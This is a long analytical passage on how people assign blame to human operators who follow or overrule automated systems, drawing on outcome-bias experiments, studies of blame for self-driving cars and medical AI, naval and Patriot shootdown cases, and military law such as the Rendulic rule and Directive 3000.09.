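The last row of the table shows that people also judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. The man who took the sure $200 got what he expected, but people thought him less wise if the gamble would have paid off. A crew that holds its fire faces the same problem when the contact turns out to be hostile.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the first group whether the result ought to count in judging a decision, and seven said no. Those seven still showed the bias, including some who thought they had ignored the result. In a fourth experiment, 29 people also predicted how competent each physician would be in future. The researchers excluded anyone who thought that results should affect this prediction, and the rest still gave lower marks to physicians whose patients had done badly.

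In the fifth experiment, students read about a classmate who drew cards for money on behalf of them both. The classmate drew first from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of winning cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, and either won both draws or lost both. Losing on the mystery deck is a good reason to switch and winning on it is a reason to stay, so the classmate who lost made the better decision. Of the 29 students whose classmate won, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

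These samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a repeat of the first experiment with 692 people, which again found outcome bias.

Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when observers do not know what the decision-maker knew. Investigators are in that position on the first day after a shootdown. They have much less reason to rely on the result months later, once they have the data tapes and testimony.

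### Officers judging officers

Military officers show outcome bias too. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers in the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case. The decision-maker either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation properly required, and each decision succeeded in one version and failed in another. Although the cases were otherwise identical, the officers considered the successful decisions more justified and better reasoned, and thought better of the people who made them. Their expectations of how someone in that role should act also influenced these judgments and, together with the outcome, determined how they assigned rewards and punishments.

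Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, tested Israeli officers again, with six versions of two cases. Failures affected the officers' evaluations more than successes did. The researchers had also expected results to matter more when norms conflicted and less when norms were clear. This held for what the officers said they would do themselves after reading the case, but not for how they judged the person in it. This suggests that clearer rules of engagement may not stop reviewers from judging a captain by the result.

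Neither experiment involved a machine. Obeying an order is a little like following a machine's recommendation, since in both cases the person can shift blame to someone or something else, but an order comes from a superior who can answer for it.

### Cars with two drivers

The most detailed experiments on blame shared between a human and a machine concern cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies in which a car kills a pedestrian while a human and a computer share control. One drives, and the other watches and can override the driver's decisions.

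In the version closest to air defense, a self-driving car carries a passenger named Hank along a two-lane mountain road. In the "missed intervention" story, a man is walking in the car's lane and the brakes fail. The car stays in its lane even though the other one is empty. Hank could override the car but does not, and the man dies. In the "bad intervention" story, the man is in the other lane and the car correctly stays in its own, but Hank overrides it and steers into him.

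Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The averages below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| What happened | Human, Study 1 | Human, Study 2 | Machine, Study 1 | Machine, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
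| Machine drives correctly; human overrides it (bad intervention) | 87 | 83 | 16 | 22 |
| Machine drives wrongly; human fails to correct it (missed intervention) | 73 | 70 | 57 | 60 |
| Human drives correctly; machine overrides (bad intervention) | 19 | 24 | 84 | 78 |
| Human drives wrongly; machine fails to correct (missed intervention) | 78 | 73 | 53 | 49 |

A human supervisor therefore received 13 or 14 points less blame for going along with a wrong machine than for overriding a right one. But much of that difference may have nothing to do with the machine, because people may blame a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act. In Study 2, participants who read about an ordinary car with no computer driver rated its driver's blame at 85 for swerving into a pedestrian and 76 for failing to swerve away from one, a gap of 9 points. The brakes also failed only in the missed-intervention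 stories, which partly excuses the driver.

In these cars, following the machine always meant doing nothing. That is also true of an air defense in automatic mode, but in semi-automatic mode the operator has to act to follow the machine and can overrule it by doing nothing. If people mainly dislike harmful actions, they might blame that operator more for following a wrong recommendation to fire than for ignoring a right one, but the car studies can't show whether they would.

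Hank drew heavy blame either way, but he was not in a double bind. Each story gave him a choice that would have killed nobody, and nothing in either story suggests that he had trouble recognizing it. People largely excused the human who drove correctly until the machine swerved, assigning that driver only 19 or 24 points of blame. An air-defense operator is less likely to be excused in this way, because correcting the machine is part of the operator's job and was not part of that driver's.

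The third study came closer to a real dilemma. Every choice now killed either one pedestrian or five, and the drivers made the choice that killed five. In the researchers' regression estimates, the human's rating fell to about 38 for wrongly overriding the machine and 41 for failing to correct it. The difference between the two is too small to matter much, but the overall drop is large. It suggests that people are far more forgiving when every option does harm.

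### Does the human shield the machine?

Awad and colleagues drew most attention to a different result, that participants blamed the machine less than the human when both drivers erred. A machine that hit the pedestrian got 76 points when it drove alone, but only 60 when a human was there to override it.

This supports half of Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. People blamed the machine less when a human was present, but they did not shift that blame to the human. In the same study, they gave 76 points of blame to the driver of an ordinary car who failed to swerve and 70 to the human who failed to correct a self-driving one. More troublingly, they gave about 30 to the passenger in a fully automated car, who had no means of overriding it.

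The gap in blame between human and machine also shrank in a more representative sample. In the fourth study, 375 people read about a crash in what looked like a newspaper article, and they blamed the human about 11 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale. In the fifth, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was 2.6 points, which is statistically reliable but so small that the public blamed the two almost equally. The last two studies used only missed interventions, so they did not test whether a representative sample would also be harsher on a human who wrongly overrides.

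Awad and colleagues worry that drivers will learn from reactions like these. A driver who expects people to blame the machine might stop trying to correct its mistakes. The researchers also mention a suspicion that some judges rely on computerized risk scores so that they will look less responsible if a person they release commits a crime.

### Doctors who accept or reject a computer's advice

Medicine allows a more direct test of the double bind, because a doctor can harm a patient either by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented both situations to a national sample of Americans acting as potential jurors, 1,356 of whom passed the comprehension checks.

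Each participant read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 milligrams every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 milligrams). Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

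Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples of American and German adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor met the standard of care.

| What the doctor did | The AI's advice was | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
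|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | Wrong | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | Wrong | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the nonstandard dose and gave the standard one | Right | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the nonstandard one | Right | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 figures, agreeing with the AI improved the doctor's rating by 1.2 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose improved it by 0.7 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. So people cared about both, but more about agreement with the AI. The doctor who rejected the AI's advice and gave a nonstandard dose got the worst rating.

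Agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating much less in the repeat. Among American adults, it added only 0.4 points, and choosing standard care added 0.3. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings in all three new samples. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings equivalent, though their test allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation, which is not negligible. In every sample, a doctor who rejected standard advice still got a clearly lower rating than one who accepted it.

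These results count against the strong form of the double bind. Each story ended with a harmed patient, yet 15 of the 16 averages are above the midpoint of the scale. Most people thought a reasonable doctor could have accepted the advice, and in most samples people also thought a reasonable doctor could have rejected it. German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople and rated every version above 5.

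The doctor in these stories had a recognized standard dose to fall back on. The closest equivalent in air defense is the service's doctrine and rules of engagement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed both the machine and their training, and no recommended penalty is on record. The Stark's officers roughly fit the bottom row, since they made little use of their equipment and skipped steps that the rules required, but nobody on the Stark consciously rejected a machine's advice.

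### A missed bleed in the brain

Participants in radiology experiments give something closer to a verdict. A team led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird at Brown University gave more than 1,300 people two malpractice cases, in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes. The first four rows below, for the brain case, come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

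| The radiologist missed the bleed, and... | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| there was no AI | 56% |
| the AI missed it too | 50% |
| the AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| the AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| the AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once (later experiment) | 75% |
| the AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result (later experiment) | 53% |

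The radiologist made the same mistake every time. The share of participants who sided with the patient was about the same whether the radiologist had agreed with a wrong AI or had no AI, but it was almost 20 percentage points higher when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. Bernstein told the university that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. If so, they would see a radiologist who overrules it as ignoring the correct answer.

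Information about the AI's mistakes reduced the share who sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also softened people's judgment of radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Military investigators could easily do the same by putting the system's known error rates in the file. The Patriot tests in which aircraft were mistaken for missiles are the kind of evidence that seems to change people's minds.

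The last two rows come from a later experiment with 282 people, described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already in view, 106 of 142 people thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 did.

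People seem to have taken the second reading as a sign of care, though it could have counted against the radiologist, who had two chances to see the bleed and missed it both times. They may have been right, because forming a view before seeing the AI's answer does protect against following bad advice. But the experiment did not include an AI that missed the bleed, so it doesn't show whether a double reading also protects a radiologist from blame for going along with a wrong AI.

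A Phalanx crew has no time to check a track twice, but a ship's captain with several minutes often can, for instance by asking one sailor to judge the track from its speed and height before looking at its label.

The radiologists in these cases all missed something, and none raised a false alarm that led to needless surgery. The experiments are therefore much more relevant to missed engagements than to wrongful ones, and they provide no basis for comparing the blame for losing a ship with the blame for shooting down an airliner.

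### Blaming oneself

People may also blame themselves less when they follow a machine's advice. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) asked people to imagine that they had gone to a shop to buy one phone, taken advice to buy another, and regretted it. The advice came from a shop clerk or from a website's algorithm. People who had followed the clerk rated their responsibility for the choice at 8.4 out of 10 on average, and those who had followed the algorithm rated theirs at 6.6. In a second scenario, set a year later, the figures were 8.1 and 6.4.

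This is weak evidence. The researchers kept only 38 of their 85 participants, and only the second of those differences was statistically significant. They found no difference in regret, disappointment or guilt. The stakes in buying a phone are also much lower than in killing someone. Still, the direction of the differences is consistent with the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, in which people felt less responsible once the software left them a single option. If operators blame themselves less for following the machine, and observers blame them less too, operators have both a personal and a professional reason to follow it.

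### Do the studies agree?

In the main car studies, the radiology cases and the first chemotherapy experiment, people blamed a human less for following a wrong machine than for overruling a right one. In the later chemotherapy experiment, this difference was clear only when the machine recommended standard care. The car study with no harmless option found hardly any difference.

By contrast, the five staff of the Israeli dairy judged obeying a false alert more harshly than doubting a true one. Obeying the false alert had cost up to 13 times as much, so outcome bias could explain their judgment. But they also knew the plant, and people who know a job well may expect an operator to do more than agree with the machine.

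It may be reasonable to blame the person who overrules, because someone who overrules a usually correct machine without a good reason is usually making a mistake. But the preference doesn't automatically change when the machine is bad. In the earlier example of the quiet sea, observers who assumed that the alarm was reliable would blame crews for rightly ignoring it. Crews who expected that blame would start firing at harmless aircraft.

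This may already affect doctors. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) notes research in which AI prompted physicians to change their minds about treatment. Such changes are good when the AI has better information than the physician, but fear of a lawsuit is a poor way to judge whether it does.

### From mock jurors to military boards

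A board of officers differs from an online volunteer in ways that could make it either more or less inclined to blame an operator. Its members know the work, and the results from the German physicians suggest that professionals judge one another less harshly than the public does. Board members can also spend months examining the evidence and debating it with one another, whereas an online participant reads a few paragraphs and decides alone.

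But Lipshitz's officers knew the work too, and they still judged identical decisions by their results. The German physicians had no stake in the imaginary hospital, whereas a navy investigating its own ship has a reputation, a weapons program and sometimes an ally to protect. Those interests could make a board more lenient, as critics of the Vincennes inquiry suspected, or lead it to blame one officer.

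Participants also knew for certain from the stories what the machine had recommended and whether the human had agreed, while a board has to work that out for itself. It isn't obvious whether Captain Rogers of the Vincennes followed a machine or overruled one, since his crew had accepted one machine's signal and misreported another's data.

Actual outcomes don't follow the laboratory pattern closely either. The Gettysburg's captain relied on identification equipment that was wrong, and investigators blamed him more than anyone else. Rogers fired even though the ship's main system had correct data, and he kept his command. The experiments are probably a better guide to how the public and the press react than to what a board will decide. They also show what changes people's minds, such as error rates or a second look, better than they predict how much blame a particular officer will get.

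Baron and Hershey suggest that people reviewing a decision that turned out badly take the point of view of the person who made it, using only what that person knew. Admiral Crowe did more or less this for Rogers in 1988 and cleared him. The method works well against outcome bias, but it starts from the captain's beliefs, and some of Rogers's beliefs were false because his own team had given him wrong information. A reviewer who stops there will excuse a captain for acting on a bad report without asking why the report was bad.

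## Legal standards and arguments over whether the double bind is real

Baron and Hershey advise judging a decision by what the person knew at the time. Judges applied a similar rule in a 1948 war crimes trial. Under the legal rule, if a captain acts on a bad report, a court must also consider what the captain did to check whether it was true.

### The Rendulic rule

In the autumn of 1944, German troops under General Lothar Rendulic retreated from Finland across Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. Rendulic expected the Soviet army to pursue him, so he forced the civilian population out and had his men destroy what they left behind. The pursuit he feared never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him for the destruction, among other charges. According to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making*, the judges considered the situation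 "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and ruled that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal. (They convicted him of other crimes, including the killing of hostages.)

But ignorance alone is not a defense. Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine* that a court considers what the commander knew "after taking all feasible measures" to establish the facts. Admiral Crowe's defense of Captain Rogers of the Vincennes focused on what Rogers believed. A court would also have had to decide whether Rogers or his adviser could feasibly have compared two altitudes on a console during a gunfight.

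Montgomery, a US Navy commander who wrote the paper at the Naval War College, points out that modern sensors make it harder to say what information is reasonably available. Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude throughout. If everything in a ship's computers counts as available, each new sensor makes a captain's ignorance harder to excuse, even when nobody could have read the extra data in time.

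The rule also covers only some of the cases, because the law of war mainly limits the harm that forces do to civilians and to the enemy. It has little to do with a captain who fails to defend his own ship or shoots down one of his own side's jets. Those officers answer under their own country's military law, so wrongly firing on an airliner and failing to fire on a missile raise different legal questions.

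### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

The Rendulic rule grew out of an older principle in national criminal law that a mistake about the facts can excuse an act that would otherwise be a crime. Piątkowski (2013), in *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, describes the rule's standard as that of a "reasonable commander", who may rely in good faith on intelligence that turns out to be outdated or false.

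A mistaken belief is honest if the person really held it, and reasonable if a careful person in the same position could have held it too. Both the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Gettysburg's captain honestly thought they were firing at missiles. The Army had taught the Patriot crew to trust the system's label, and they had almost nothing to check it against. Montgomery reports that the Army cleared the lieutenant in charge because "she made the best call with the information she had". The Gettysburg's investigators called the captain's decision unreasonable, partly because his sailors had watched the identification equipment fail for weeks.

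A government can also owe compensation for a death caused by a mistake, even if no individual deserves punishment for it. The United States argued before the International Court of Justice that the Vincennes had fired in self-defense. Montgomery cites the lawyer David Linnan, who called the shootdown "mistaken self-defense" and thought the mistake did not excuse the use of force. Iran and the United States settled in 1996, so the court never ruled.

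### Dereliction of duty

The board that examined the Stark's officers recommended trying two of them for dereliction of duty. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether willfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency" (inefficiency without a reasonable excuse).

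The basic offense of dereliction does not require a bad result. A watch officer who ignores an order to warn approaching aircraft is derelict even if every aircraft turns out to be harmless. The sinking of a ship does not make its watch officer derelict if the officer did everything the job required. However, the current rules allow a heavier sentence if the neglect kills or badly injures someone.

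The Manual for Courts-Martial also excludes ineptitude, so someone who makes an honest effort but lacks the ability to do the job has not committed this offense. That would be a strong defense for the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" without understanding that they would fire, because the Army had trained its operators poorly. It would have helped the Stark's tactical action officer much less, because he knew how to send a radio warning and told a sailor to wait.

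### The captain answers for everything

Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is "absolute". A captain can delegate work but remains responsible even when somebody else has the watch. The Stark's captain was held responsible even though he was in his cabin when the Iraqi pilot fired.

Montgomery thinks this tradition shapes how the Navy uses its machines. Because the captain must answer for whatever Aegis does, the Navy makes sure a person can approve or block a shot. This creates an "unreasonable expectation of near-omniscience" in a captain, who has to watch for many kinds of threat from every direction.

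Montgomery also complains that no individual was held accountable for the Vincennes or Patriot shootdowns, and warns that people may take less care if they feel shielded from the consequences. Montgomery overlooks the reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shootdown. The two complaints are compatible, because a service can expect too much of its captains and still ask too little about what they did after an incident occurs.

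Under the tradition of absolute responsibility, a captain must explain what happened, but the Navy is free to accept the explanation, and punishment is not automatic. Rogers, for example, kept his command. This responsibility is also much broader than criminal liability, since a court-martial still requires proof of the captain's own fault.

### What Directive 3000.09 tells an operator

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and engage targets is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, replaced the 2012 original. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates that order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 text.

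The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of Defense's summary, people who authorize or operate the weapons must also use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. This wording does not specify when an operator should rely on the machine, so an officer who accepted a false label and one who rejected a true one could both claim to have used appropriate judgment.

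The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a "flexible term". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available and how the system might fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the earlier text.

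Some flexibility is sensible. In the invented example of the quiet and dangerous seas, the same alarm justified opposite policies, so a single rule would have been wrong in one of them. But flexibility leaves somebody closer to the deployment to supply the guidance. The directive does require evidence that a system is reliable under realistic conditions, and those results would help an operator who received them.

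The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the directive slightly more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. A Phalanx operator can override the gun but may have only six seconds to understand what it is doing.

Congress has considered stronger language. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill under which weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the same phrase in its title. The committee's wording could increase the blame on operators, because it would make them responsible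 without defining when trust is justified. It could also help them, because weapons would have to be designed and used to make such responsibility possible. An officer whose screen did not show whether a plane was climbing could argue that the Navy had not met that requirement.

### The case for the bind

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods have described a trap for workers who use procedures. Investigators fault them for being inflexible if they follow a procedure in a situation it doesn't suit, and for breaking the rules if they adapt it and the result is bad. Workers have to choose before they know whether the procedure suits the situation.

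Automated defenses fit this description well, because relying on the machine is often standard procedure. A Patriot crew in 2003 had learned to trust the system. If an operator had overruled the system's missile label on a hunch and the missile had been real, the Army would have had a simple case against them.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Dekker and the engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that operators' errors are products of their working environment. Reviewers with hindsight look for what the operator did wrong and neglect what made sense at the time. Dobbe's example is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators acknowledged the driver's error but also found that the car's design had allowed him to rely too much on the automation.

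Montgomery's paper opens with a hypothetical attack that illustrates the same problem. The destroyer USS Nitze is sailing near a disputed reef in the South China Sea in peacetime. Its captain has set Aegis to require permission before firing, which is standard practice there because an accidental launch could look like an attack on China. When supersonic missiles appear, the alarm sounds with less than five seconds left, too late for the crew to respond. The ship is lost even though the captain followed procedure. Automatic mode might have saved it, but might also have started a war.

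Superiors can also issue warnings that let them blame an operator later. Commander Carlson of the USS Sides, the frigate whose crew saw Flight 655 climbing, told the BBC in 2000 that daily intelligence messages had projected the worst case. If anything happened, he said, "they could go back to the file and pull out a warning". A captain who acted on every such message would soon have fired at something harmless. But such warnings are sometimes justified. The Stark's officers received accurate ones about indiscriminate Iraqi attacks and gave them too little weight.

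Montgomery sees the deepest conflict in the law itself. The principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets, while commanders have a right to defend themselves (and, under the Navy's rules, a responsibility to defend their ships). These duties can conflict when an aircraft is unidentified.

The practical conflict is real because either choice may kill people, but the legal conflict is smaller. The principle of distinction requires a captain to make feasible checks and not to aim at civilians. It does not require the captain to be right, so a captain who makes those checks and then fires on a reasonable but false belief has arguably met both duties.

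### The case against it

In the famous cases, different people were blamed for different errors, most of which could have been remedied at the time. These cases don't show that the same person, with the same evidence, would have been blamed whichever available option they chose.

| Person | Main criticism | What the person could probably have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical action officer, USS Stark | Delayed the warning and did not prepare the ship | Made the radio call, turned the ship and readied the decoys |
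| Air-defense adviser, USS Vincennes | Passed on reports without checking them | Compared two altitudes on his console |
| Patriot tactical director, second shootdown | Did not abort the missile | Aborted it, if he understood in time what had happened |
| Captain, USS Gettysburg | Fired at returning jets | Asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air |
| Patriot lieutenant, first shootdown | None; the Army cleared her | Little, given what the crew could see |

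Some alternatives in the last column are harder than others. A radio call is easy, comparing altitudes in a noisy room is harder, and aborting a missile that nobody meant to launch is harder still. But none of them required the person to guess correctly whether the contact was hostile. Three days before the attack on the Stark, the crew of the Coontz had already shown how much they could do under the 1987 rules without firing.

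The tribunal that acquitted Rendulic used similar reasoning against another general, who had fought resistance fighters in occupied territory. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), the judges did not accept that his only choices were defeat and crime. They held that if he had too few troops to keep order lawfully, he could have limited his operations or withdrawn. A captain who claims to have had only two choices should expect to be asked whether there was a third.

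Philosophers since Thomas Aquinas have distinguished dilemmas that trap an innocent person from those a person creates by an earlier wrong. Someone who makes two incompatible promises will have to break one, but could have avoided this by not making the second. Rogers was in a comparable position if his critics are right that he brought the gunfight, and the distraction it caused, on himself.

This argument is stronger against captains than against their crews. The sailors on the Vincennes did not decide to go north, and the Patriot lieutenant did not write the Army's training program. A subordinate can be trapped without having done anything wrong when a superior's earlier choice removed every good option. The double bind is therefore most plausible for a junior operator who has seconds to act, one source of information and a mode that somebody else selected. The Army's treatment of the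 Patriot lieutenant shows that even such an operator can escape an official finding of fault.

The alternatives in the table are also easier to see now. An officer who made every recommended check and still lost the ship might have been criticized for some other omission, because a long enough list of precautions will always contain one that the crew skipped. Critics should therefore be able to show that, before anything went wrong, the missing step was part of the operator's job or obviously useful.

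### Moral luck

In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published a pair of papers on moral luck, the idea that factors outside people's control can affect how much blame they deserve. Nagel compared two drivers who have neglected their brakes. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, while the other meets no one and gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver far more, although both were equally careless.

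The two missiles the Gettysburg fired in a single night offer an even closer comparison. The first destroyed a jet, and the second passed just behind another. The second decision was arguably worse, since there had been more time to realize the mistake, but it did less damage. Luck also affects which situations people face. Some other ship's watch was probably just as relaxed during one of the 330 harmless Iraqi flights before the attack on the Stark, and nobody investigated it.

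Nagel thought that a careful driver who hits a child will feel terrible but is not blameworthy and has no reason for self-reproach. On this view, bad luck makes existing negligence look worse but can't turn good conduct into bad, so a careful operator would have a way out of the double bind.

But Nagel argued that for some decisions made under uncertainty, such as starting a revolution, there may be no choice that protects a person from reproach however things turn out. This is close to the strong form of the double bind. The Rendulic rule implies the opposite, at least for criminal guilt. The rule seems the better guide for operators, because a revolutionary chooses to risk other people's lives, whereas a watch officer has been ordered to the console and has to do something when a contact appears.

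Williams was more interested in how the person who caused the harm should feel. He called the special regret of a blameless driver "agent-regret", and thought something would be wrong with a driver who felt no more than a bystander. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a military example. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

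Ramos immediately told his commander that it had been his decision and responsibility. No automated weapon was involved, and nothing in his account suggests that he was careless. He accepted that he had to answer for the decision, which is different from admitting negligence. If reviewers treat such statements as confessions, officers will stop making them.

### What is wrong with automation bias?

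Philosophers have recently tried to identify which kinds of reliance on a machine deserve blame. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which operators follow a cue without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which they see that evidence and follow the cue anyway. They treat the weak form as a kind of negligence and think that in the strong form, operators hand over a judgment they had a duty to make.

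On their account, evidence counts as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could realistically recognize it as contradicting the machine. An unreasonable workload can make evidence inaccessible, in which case the operator's error is not automation bias. This standard would clear the Patriot lieutenant of automation bias if her crew had no usable sign that the "missile" was a jet. The Vincennes case is harder, because the console showed the plane's altitude but not that it was climbing.

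Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot shootdowns as examples of automation bias, and say the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. But while knowing that a system sometimes fails should make an operator more cautious, only evidence that it is wrong about a particular track gives the operator a reason to prefer another answer.

They also argue that an operator who ignores contrary evidence can't justify the decision just by citing the system's usual reliability, because the service put a human there to consider the reasons in the case at hand. This is persuasive when the contrary evidence is good, but when it is weak, the system's record is one of the most relevant facts about the case. In the Israeli dairy, an operator who doubted an alert was still almost certain to be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be rational when a machine clearly outperforms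 people and they cannot check its answer, so the disagreement is mostly about cases in between.

One of their examples shows how easily people slip back into judging decisions by their outcomes. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 cases, they replaced their own estimate with the AI's. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, and only the 38 count as automation bias. Yet the pathologists may have reasoned the same way in all 67 cases. The totals suggest that the group deferred to the AI slightly too often, but a wrong answer alone can't show that a particular pathologist was biased.

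The paper also discusses fear of blame, citing a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions, though many of them did not consider it especially reliable. It also describes doctors who follow a prescription-monitoring system because departing from it could mark them as overprescribers. These professionals are not in a double bind, since following the machine protects them. The danger is that their institutions have made it safer for them to agree with the machine than to use good judgment.

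### Relief from command without blame

Some people think an officer who may have done nothing morally wrong should still lose the command. A command is a position of trust, and nobody has a right to keep it. If a crew no longer believes in its captain, or superiors doubt that the captain can handle the next emergency, the superiors can reasonably choose someone else. On this view, removing a captain is a decision about the ship's future and requires less evidence than a finding of negligence.

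The Pentagon took roughly this approach when it removed the Stark's officers for a "lack of confidence" before the Navy had decided on any penalty. The policy also encourages captains to prevent problems that an investigator could never trace to them, for example by asking about the radar every morning because they will be held responsible if it is broken.

But the distinction is much clearer in regulations than in its effects on an officer's career. An officer who loses a command may never get another, and neighbors, employers and reporters will assume that the officer did something wrong. Crowe saw this problem on a smaller scale when he asked for the withdrawal of the Vincennes adviser's supposedly private letter of censure. Elish uses the term "liability sponges" for operators who take on responsibility that nobody else has taken. Removing an officer without assigning blame can have the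 same effect, because the public associates that officer with the failure while the service avoids saying who was at fault.

Relief without blame is easier to defend if the service says plainly that it has found no misconduct, protects the officer's rank and pension, and offers another job of similar standing. If it won't do these things, it is in effect punishing the officer and should have to prove a fault. Even with these protections, a captain who loves the job will feel punished by the removal.

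### Remedies

The most direct remedy for outcome bias would be to hide the outcome. A service could give some reviewers a file that ends at the moment of firing and ask them to judge the decision before they learn what the contact was. This would be impossible after a famous disaster unless someone disguised the details. It would work better as a routine review, with files from successful engagements and near misses mixed in. Reviewers would sometimes criticize a crew whose shot had turned out well, which a service might find awkward, but they would also learn how ordinary crews behave.

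Better records would help with disputes about what operators knew. The Vincennes's tapes could not establish why a sailor reported that the climbing airliner was descending. A recording of every screen and conversation might have done so. Such a recording would also help distinguish an operator who never called up the contrary evidence from one who had it on the screen, but it would not show whether the second operator took it in.

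Recordings can mislead reviewers, who can pause them in a quiet room and notice a number that was on screen for two seconds among dozens of others. Reviewers should first watch the recording at normal speed, with the competing voices and alarms, before anyone points out the important number. The file should also note which of the system's known faults the crew had heard about.

To help prevent the error, Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "reflection machines", which prompt users to think critically about a recommendation, and "defeaters", which warn them that a particular output may be unreliable. On the Gettysburg, a warning that friendly replies were getting stuck in the software could have been very valuable. But the researchers propose these tools for tasks without severe time pressure. A prompt to reflect would use up much of a Phalanx operator's six seconds, so any warning there has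 to come before the attack, when the crew chooses the mode.

Someone senior often makes that choice, which is the reason for holding senior commanders accountable for mode settings. A commander who orders automatic mode could record the expected threat, the system's known weaknesses, the friendly traffic in the area and when a crew should change the setting. An operator who followed the order would then have some protection, and investigators would have a standard written before the failure. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has published five draft unit procedures for AI targeting because the army's formal doctrine process had not yet released its own.

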